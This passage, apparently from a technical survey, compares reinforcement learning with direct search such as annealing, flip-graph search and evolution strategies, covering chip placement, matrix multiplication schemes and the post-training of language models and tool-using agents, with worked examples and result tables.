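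Wire length is only part of what makes a good chip, and Chen and colleagues found that agents trained to minimize it often fall short of human experts. They learned a reward from 50 expert-assisted layouts of one design by splitting each layout into steps and training a model to score the expert's positions above others. An agent trained on this reward did about as well as the expert on that design. On new designs, its layouts were among the least congested in a comparison that included the classical program DREAMPlace, which had no expert layouts to learn from.

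RL is attractive here mainly because what an agent learns on one chip can carry over to the next. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained their agent on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. It could then lay out an unfamiliar block in under a second. After 12 more hours of training on that block, it did better than an agent trained from scratch for 24 hours.

But the agent has to learn good choices for a vast number of partial layouts, which are useful only as steps toward a complete one. It also can't move a macro after placing it, so an early mistake affects all later placements.

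### Changing a finished solution

Local search starts with a complete solution, makes a small change and keeps it if the cost falls. It can get stuck even when a better solution exists. For example, the order A B C D has a cost of 7, and none of the six possible swaps of two components lowers it, although C D A B has a cost of only 5.

Simulated annealing escapes by sometimes accepting a worse solution. If a change raises the cost by d, the program accepts it with probability

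e^(−d/t)

where t is a number known as the temperature. In the version that Mirhoseini and colleagues describe, t falls by the same factor at every step. Suppose it starts at 2 and ends at 0.02:

1. The program proposes swapping A and C, which gives C B A D and raises the cost from 7 to 9. At t = 2 it accepts with probability e⁻¹, or about 0.37. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.25 and makes the swap.
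2. It proposes swapping B and D, which gives C D A B and lowers the cost to 5. It always accepts an improvement.

Halfway through the run, t is 0.2, and the program would accept the first swap only about once in 22,000 attempts. It therefore explores widely at first and later settles into one good solution. Ordinary annealing learns nothing that helps with the next chip, but it needs no training.

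### The chip placement dispute

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that their agent beat annealing on five TPU blocks. They ran annealing 80 times with different settings and kept the best results. Those runs took 2,880 CPU-hours, compared with 1,920 for RL, counting one GPU as ten CPUs. Annealing's layouts still had 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion on average. The RL figure excludes pre-training, which took 19,200 CPU-hours by the same count but serves every block the agent later places. The agent also beat RePlAce, a classical program that runs in under an hour on one CPU but produced unusable layouts for three of the five blocks.

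Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested an open version of the method on other designs and found that annealing did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objected that this was not a test of their method:

- Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the agent. On one public design, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in 6.
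- They had used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- They had stopped training too early on at least four designs.
- Their designs used older 45 and 12 nanometre technology, while the TPU blocks were below 7.

Goldie and colleagues also described a 2020 study in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing their source. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google later used 10, 15 and 25 of its layouts in three successive TPU generations. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the agent practises on blocks from earlier generations before working on current ones.

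Cheng and colleagues answered most of the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from the pre-trained agent that Google had released in 2024, added 7-nanometre designs and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested. They used 256 programs to collect experience and kept 8 GPUs. They cited earlier work by Google researchers as evidence that more collectors only speed up training and that 8 GPUs are enough.

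They also improved the annealing program, which now paused its 80 parallel runs nine times and each time copied the eight best layouts over the others. This lowered the cost by up to 26% compared with their earlier version, using a quarter of the processors. The quality of the annealing program can therefore matter as much as the choice between annealing and RL.

Annealing had the lowest cost in six of nine tests and AlphaChip in the other three. The table compares the pre-trained AlphaChip with annealing on three designs, counting a GPU as ten CPUs and leaving out Google's pre-training:

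| Design | AlphaChip's cost | Annealing's cost | AlphaChip's CPU-hours | Annealing's CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 0.970 | 0.878 | 21,507 | 896 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.108 | 1.175 | 30,707 | 952 |
| Ariane enlarged fourfold, 7 nm | 0.707 | 0.693 | 63,400 | 798 |

On three smaller designs, an agent trained from scratch reached good layouts in about the same time as a pre-trained one, so pre-training mattered less there than Google had reported. But on the enlarged Ariane design, training from scratch failed altogether.

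The cost in these tests is a quick estimate that poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Across 30 layouts of one design, its rank correlation was 0.40 with the final wire length and below 0.1 with two measures of timing. Annealing produced shorter final wires than the pre-trained agent in seven of the nine tests, while the agent did better on one of the timing measures in six. A commercial program produced the shortest wires in eight tests, and it needed less than 3 CPU-hours on BlackParrot. Goldie and colleagues had already replied that weak correlations are common in machine learning, since language models also train on a noisy target, the next word.

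As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside replication of the 2021 results, though Google says another of its own teams replicated them. TPU blocks are confidential, so outsiders cannot test annealing on the blocks where AlphaChip did best. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they meet production standards, but it doesn't show that they beat strong annealing. On the designs anyone can test, annealing usually scores better on the placement objective than AlphaChip and uses a small fraction of the computing.

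The two methods can also work together. For one TPU generation, Google ran annealing on the agent's finished layouts, which shortened the wires by about 1%. It later replaced that step with a greedy one that took a few minutes.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Strassen found a scheme that takes seven, and applying it recursively multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. A scheme is a list of products that can be checked with algebra, so the only question is how short the list can be.

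In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search into a single-player game. Each move removes the contribution of one product from the multiplication task, the player loses a point for each move, and the game ends when nothing is left. A neural network trained by RL chose the moves with the help of a planner. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found schemes with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and 96 for 5×5. Splitting the search into steps adds a lot of repetition, because the order of the products doesn't matter. Strassen's seven products alone correspond to 7! = 5,040 different games.

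Kauers and Moosbauer soon reduced the 5×5 figure to 95 by a method that involves no learning. As *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) recounts, they introduced the flip graph, in which every point is a complete, correct scheme. Write each product as abc, where a combines entries of the first matrix, b combines entries of the second, and c records where the result goes. The search then uses two kinds of move:

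1. A flip rewrites two products that share a factor: abc + ab′c′ = a(b + b′)c + ab′(c′ − c). The scheme is still correct and has the same length.
2. A reduction merges two products that share two factors: abc + abc′ = ab(c + c′). This saves a multiplication.

The program makes random flips until a reduction becomes possible. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) explains that Arai and colleagues added a "plus" move that lengthens the scheme to escape a dead end, much as annealing accepts a worse solution. They also started from good schemes for smaller matrices. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes how they extended a 7-product scheme for two 2×2 matrices to an 11-product scheme for a 2×2 and a 2×3 matrix, shortened what they could, and continued this way up to 5×5. Flip-graph search can therefore reuse earlier schemes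 without training a network.

Only some schemes of a given length lead to shorter ones, so the program in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) keeps a varied pool of them. It searches in simple arithmetic, such as modulo 2, then checks which schemes also work for ordinary numbers. Earlier, Moosbauer and Poole searched only symmetric schemes, which are far fewer, and found one with 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and one with 153 for 6×6.

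In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a learned method, succeeded where flip-graph search had not. It found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve is itself a direct search. Its learned part is a language model that proposes changes to a whole program. An automatic test scores the result, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes.

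Records for other sizes keep falling. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports shorter schemes for 79 sizes, found with a laptop and larger machines. On a workstation with 20 processor cores, the search typically found one to five improvements a day. For a 4×4 matrix times a 4×10 matrix, it found a scheme that is more efficient than Strassen's when applied repeatedly to large matrices. Beating Strassen's at this size requires a scheme with at most 115 multiplications, compared with 160 by the usual method. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) added more results a few months later.

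These records show that RL's early lead on this problem did not depend on anything only RL could do. They do not compare the methods at equal budgets, because later searches could start from published schemes and had known totals to beat.

### Searching over policies

A program can treat a policy as a finished object too. It describes the policy by a list of numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, runs it for whole episodes and records only the average total reward, F(θ). A simple random search picks a random direction ε, tries a small step σ both ways and moves towards the better side:

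θ ← θ + α × ε × [F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] / (2σ)

Here α sets the size of the move. Evolution strategies test a population of random changes at once and combine them, giving more weight to those that scored well.

In the earlier example of two rooms that look alike, an agent that goes east with probability p earns −(2p − 1)² per step on average. Suppose p is 0.8, σ is 0.1, ε is 1 and α is 0.05:

1. With p = 0.9 the agent earns −0.64 per step, and with p = 0.7 it earns −0.16.
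2. The difference is −0.48. Dividing by 0.2 gives a slope of −2.4.
3. The program adds 0.05 × (−2.4) to p, which falls to 0.68.

The next update gives about 0.61, and p then approaches 1/2, the best policy without memory. Random search can settle on this policy, unlike Q-learning, because it needs only an average score for each policy, not the value of each action in each state. That average exists whether or not the observations have the Markov property. Rules that drift over time remain a problem because scores must be comparable from one trial to the next. The search also cannot find a policy that its list of numbers does not describe, such as alternating between east and west when the agent has no memory.

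The disadvantage of direct search is that it gets only one number from each episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with its own random reward that depends only on the action at that step. A method that uses only the total has to estimate an action's effect from the sum of all 100 rewards, rather than from that action's own reward. The variance is then about 100 times as large, so the method needs about 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. When only the finished object has a score, as in AlphaChip's version of chip placement, there are no step rewards to ignore, so direct search doesn't have this disadvantage.

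*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that using many processors could partly make up for the loss. Each processor tests its own random changes to the policy and can recreate the other processors' changes from shared random seeds, so they only have to exchange scores. The approach was competitive with the RL methods of the time on simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

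Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a much simpler policy, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations. On standard tasks that require simulated robots to walk or run, their random search needed no more experience than the best RL methods and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. This let them run hundreds of random seeds, and the results varied so much between runs that they doubted the usual ways of measuring how much experience an algorithm needs.

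This was partly a finding about the benchmarks, since it showed that walking and running in these simulations don't require a neural network. The search is also limited by the number of weights, because each random direction tests only one combination of them. A policy of this kind has 102 weights for HalfCheetah (17 observations times 6 motors), but 6,392 for the standard Humanoid. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) used a similar search to imitate recorded behaviour. Its method was competitive on some of the robots, but not on Humanoid or the four-legged Ant within a reasonable training time. RL methods that store individual steps and reuse each one many times, such as soft actor-critic, have since reached higher scores on these tasks with less experience.

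## Training language models: is it a sequential decision problem?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict text, then often train it further with RL on a score for each finished answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the standard way of treating this second stage as an MDP:

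| Part of the MDP | For a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all the tokens so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | The new token joins the end of the text, with no randomness |
| Reward | 0 until the answer ends, then a score, such as 1 for a right answer |
| Discount factor | Usually 1 |

This process has the Markov property because the state is the whole history. For the same reason, no state occurs twice within an answer. Training can reuse a prompt, but a model with 128,000 possible tokens has about 16 billion possible two-token openings for its answer, so long answers to the same prompt soon stop sharing states.

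The same problem can also be described as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is a single action, and the score is its reward. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Raising the log-probability of a good answer means raising the log-probability of each of its tokens, so treating the whole answer as one action can lead to the same update as treating each token as an action.

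This rewriting works for any problem with a known start and no randomness. Even the combination lock becomes a bandit if each action is a whole combination, but that loses any feedback on single digits. So the practical question is whether using the intermediate steps improves a training method.

### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that one of the most widely used methods gains nothing from them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

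Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Samineni and colleagues simplify the GRPO objective in four steps:

1. Drop the penalty for moving away from the original model, which other researchers had found to have little effect.
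2. Assume that no token's probability has changed enough since sampling for GRPO's limit on large changes to apply.
3. Take the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for all of them.
4. Assume that every reward is 0 or 1. All the right answers to a prompt then share one positive weight, and all the wrong ones share one negative weight, before GRPO divides by each answer's length.

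Training then reduces to weighted supervised learning on the model's own answers. It makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. If a share p of the answers is right, each right answer has weight √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong answer has weight −√(p/(1 − p)), so a right answer has a large effect when right answers are rare.

To test whether these varying weights matter, the researchers replaced them with 0.5 and −0.5. They kept the limit on large changes and, as in GRPO, skipped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. They also tried training on right answers alone. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved:

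| Model and task | GRPO | Filtered, right and wrong answers | Filtered, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | not reported |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

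The filtered method with both kinds of answer mostly matches GRPO, but it scores 5.5 points lower on Countdown with the 1.5B model. PPO, which estimates a value for each partial answer, scored 81.9 with DeepSeek-Math-7B, so assigning credit more finely didn't help there either.

However, the filtered method differs from ordinary supervised learning because the model generates its own data and learns to avoid its wrong answers. Subtracting 0.5 from rewards of 1 and 0 gives exactly the weights 0.5 and −0.5, so the method is REINFORCE, a classic RL method, with a fixed baseline, apart from the limit on changes and any scaling by length. The equivalence therefore doesn't mean that GRPO is RL in name only, though the results show that a simple score for the whole answer is nearly enough on these tasks.

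### Why answers get longer

Answers often become longer during RL, which DeepSeek-R1's developers took as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Samineni and colleagues offer another explanation. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gives each token −0.0058 if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones, while short right answers are encouraged more per token than long ones.

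On Countdown with the 1.5B model, the average length of wrong answers first fell and then rose substantially, while right answers grew only slightly. Wrong answers also grew longer under the filtered method that trained on both right and wrong answers, but not when the model trained on right answers alone. These results fit the explanation well.

The division by length causes this bias. Samineni and colleagues trace it to the MDP formulation and its equal credit for all tokens, but equal credit alone does not produce it. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division while still giving every token the same credit. The experiment used one small model and answers of at most 1,024 tokens, so we cannot conclude from it that longer reasoning is useless on harder problems.

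The discount factor would also affect the length of answers. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 100 tokens would be worth about 0.90 and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.37. Yang and colleagues report that researchers have rarely tried discount factors other than 1.

### Changing the weights at random

Evolution strategies depart further from the sequential view than the bandit reading does, because they ignore tokens altogether and search over the model's weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round tests 30 copies of the model, each with different random noise added to its weights. The copies answer the training questions, always choosing their most likely token. The method then takes each copy's average reward, subtracts the mean across copies and divides by the standard deviation.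 The result determines how far the original weights move in the direction of that copy's noise or away from it.

As with chip layouts, only the finished answer gets a score, so there are no rewards for individual steps that direct search would ignore. The number of weights should still make the search hard, and earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of much smaller networks. One possible reason 30 copies are enough is that only a few directions in the space of weights matter much for a given task.

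On Countdown, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21.3 for GRPO with groups of eight answers. But the GRPO results look weak. Qiu and colleagues' Qwen-2.5-1.5B solved 13.9% of problems after training with GRPO and 37.3% after training with evolution strategies, whereas Samineni and colleagues' solved 71.4% after training with GRPO. The two teams used different versions of the model and different puzzles, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between the two GRPO scores is large enough to cast doubt on the size of evolution strategies' advantage.

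A newer comparison found a much smaller difference. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B separately on four tasks:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 rounds | Evolution strategy, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
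| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The two methods differed more in their side effects than in their accuracy on the trained tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy changed the weights about 90 to 110 times as much as GRPO did. The evolution strategy lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

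Most of the movement appears to be a random walk in directions that don't affect the task. After T rounds with N copies and a step size α, such a walk in d dimensions covers a distance of about

α √(dT / N)

For 4 billion weights, 100 rounds, 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075, this is about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured about the same value after the first task.

Both comparisons used tasks that a model completes in a single answer. A method that does not define states or actions can compete with RL on such tasks.

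### Credit for single tokens

A bandit method can still waste information in the tokens. *OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal credit for a token as the change it makes to the model's chance of finishing with a right answer. Suppose this chance is 0.4 at the start of a problem. The model sets up the right equation, which raises it to 0.7, and then makes an arithmetic slip, which lowers it to 0.1. The final answer is wrong, so the chance ends at 0. The credits are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.1, which sum to the total change of −0.4. GRPO would discourage the good equation as well as the slip.

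Over many samples this mistake tends to average out, because answers with the right equation succeed more often. Whole-answer credit is a Monte Carlo method, like the one that gave the correct values for the red and blue doors, so it accounts for delayed effects. Its weakness is noise, which gets worse when a few decisive tokens are scattered among thousands of others.

The main difficulty in assigning credit to smaller parts of an answer is estimating the chance of success from a partial answer. PPO trains a second network to do this, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes as notoriously difficult for sequences of thousands of tokens. Another approach trains a model to score each reasoning step. A third samples several continuations from the same partial answer and counts how many succeed. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one such method,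 TreeRPO, which builds a tree of continuations. Sampling this way is possible because text can serve as its own simulator, and a program can return to any earlier point by deleting what follows.

### A current board instead of a list of moves

The choice of state can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, first showed this with small neural networks and a ten-step combination lock. At each step, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A network given its current position learned to open the lock within 30,000 training steps. A network given its past actions instead had not opened it after 800,000 steps, although those actions determine the position exactly.

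They then trained language models on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) and Futoshiki (filling a grid with numbers that obey inequality signs). The model chose one move at a time and got a reward only for solving the puzzle. One version saw the starting board and a list of its moves, another saw only the current board, and a third saw the current board together with all earlier boards and moves. Each had a short period of supervised training before GRPO. These are the percentages solved by Qwen3-4B:

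| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Current board, earlier boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |

(A second table in the paper gives 93.5, 2.3 and 0.1 for the first row.) On puzzles harder than those in training, the current-board model solved 31.6% of the Sokoban puzzles and 42.6% of the Futoshiki puzzles, while the model with past moves solved none.

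Further tests suggest that the model with past moves failed at Sokoban and Futoshiki for different reasons. With more supervised examples and no RL, it solved 57.9% of Futoshiki puzzles, close to the current-board model's 62.5%. When both models were given the true advantage of each move during RL, it solved 54.8% and the current-board model solved 64.8%. So a list of moves is a usable state for Futoshiki, but it was very hard to learn from when the reward came only at the end. In Sokoban, the model with past moves solved only 2.2% of puzzles even after the longer supervised training, compared with 56.2% for the current-board model, so the difficulty there seems to be working out where the boxes are.

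Yuan and Xie's further conclusion, that models given the full record rely mainly on the current board, is only partly right. Such a model solved almost nothing without the current board, but in Sokoban its solve rate also fell from 58.2% to 3.1% without the history.

There are several reasons to doubt that gains this large would carry over to ordinary language model training:

- The researchers did not let the models reason in words before a move. When allowed to, a model often predicted later boards in its reasoning, and so supplied the missing state itself.
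- Training used the true rules of each puzzle to update the board. During testing, another language model did this. In Yuan and Xie's error bound, a model that predicts the next state wrongly with probability ε adds up to 2H³ε to the loss over H steps. With 20 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 16 out of a possible 20.
- The designer has to know what belongs in the state. A puzzle's board is enough, but nobody has a comparable description of a half-finished argument.

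Software is a more promising case, because the current files and test results contain most of what a programmer needs for the next edit. Yuan and Xie also suggest using the lemmas proved so far as the state in a mathematical proof, or the latest draft when a model revises its own text. Many systems already summarise long histories, but a summary may leave out something relevant. A model may learn to write its own summaries. In the Markovian Thinker, a 2025 system that reasons in fixed-length chunks, the model learned to end each chunk with the notes it needed to continue.

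### Whether RL adds abilities

Samineni and colleagues suggest that RL may only refine what a model can already do. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised pass@1 for Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, so the original model solved more problems when given 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small mathematics model got right only after RL. The original model solved each at least once in 64 attempts.

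With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers are wrong, because their advantages are all zero. If the model answers correctly one time in a thousand, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 0.8% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that no method in this family can make progress if the original model never produces a correct answer.

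RL can make a long solution practical for the first time by improving steps the model can already do. If a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.7, it solves the problem about 3% of the time. At 0.95 per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL produces new abilities by training simpler skills that combine into solutions the original model lacked. Help with exploration can also let RL train a model on problems it could not solve before. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave a little guidance on selected problems that the model never solved, so that some attempts succeeded and RL had something to reinforce. This improved pass@256 more consistently than plain RL did.

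The state matters here too. Before RL, Yuan and Xie's model that was given the current board solved 11% of Futoshiki puzzles at least once in 128 attempts. After RL, it solved 85%. The model given past moves improved only from 5% to 7%.

These results are better evidence about exploration than about whether the problem is sequential. Bandit and sequential methods can both discover a new answer if they sample it, and both can miss one they never try. The boundary between problems a model can and cannot solve is also imprecise. A model that samples from all its tokens gives every possible answer some probability, so "cannot solve" means "did not solve in the attempts allowed".

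### Agents that use tools

The bandit reading becomes much less natural when a model can search the web, run programs or talk to a user. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MDP changes. Each token the model writes still simply joins the text, but at the end of the model's turn the environment adds a search result, an error message or a reply that the model could not predict with certainty. The model can then no longer choose a whole run as one action, and needs a policy that specifies what to do after each possible response.

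Part of the state is also hidden. *ProgAgent* (2026) treats tool use as a POMDP, in which the agent sees the outputs of its tools but not the full state of the environment. For example, an agent repairing software may not know what is in a file it hasn't opened. Opening the file now may lead to a better edit ten steps later, so the value of gathering information is delayed. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be undone, which rules out returning to an earlier point and sampling again.

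A final reward is therefore harder to learn from. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit at the boundaries between tool calls, where the information available to the agent changes. *Let It Flow* (2025) defines an MDP whose actions are chunks of text, each ending in an interaction with the environment. A run of 20 tool calls then involves about 20 decisions instead of thousands.

Oh and colleagues found that ordinary RL may already produce step-level credit as a by-product. If a trained policy π∗ is optimal for reward minus a penalty of weight β for departing from a reference policy π_ref, the advantage of an action is exactly

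A∗(s, a) = β log [ π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

The better an action is than the alternatives, the more likely training makes it, even when the environment is random. Real models are not exactly optimal, but scores based on this formula were better than confidence-based scores at choosing between runs and predicting failures. So a model trained only on final rewards can still learn to tell good steps from bad ones.

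Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether RL adds more when a task requires several dependent steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool, once with GRPO and once by imitating expert solutions. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent first has to find out who the director is, and no number of attempts with a single search can replace the second one. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts:

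| Problems | Original | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the agent's abilities specifically on tasks with dependent steps, but their numbers are too small to support this firmly. On the dependent searches, GRPO gained five problems and lost one. If training had no effect on which problems were solvable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The gains and losses were the same on the independent searches. The contrast with imitation is stronger, since on the dependent searches GRPO solved nine problems that imitation did not, and imitation solved only one that GRPO did not. Most of the improvement came from using the retrieved information better, not from choosing better searches.

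*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in agents that search for information. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best result from two attempts was better on average than the original model's best from sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could not find those solutions with more attempts, but an improvement of this size matters in practice. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that most evaluations of such agents still measure only success on the whole task, so they cannot show whether RL improved the agents' intermediate decisions.
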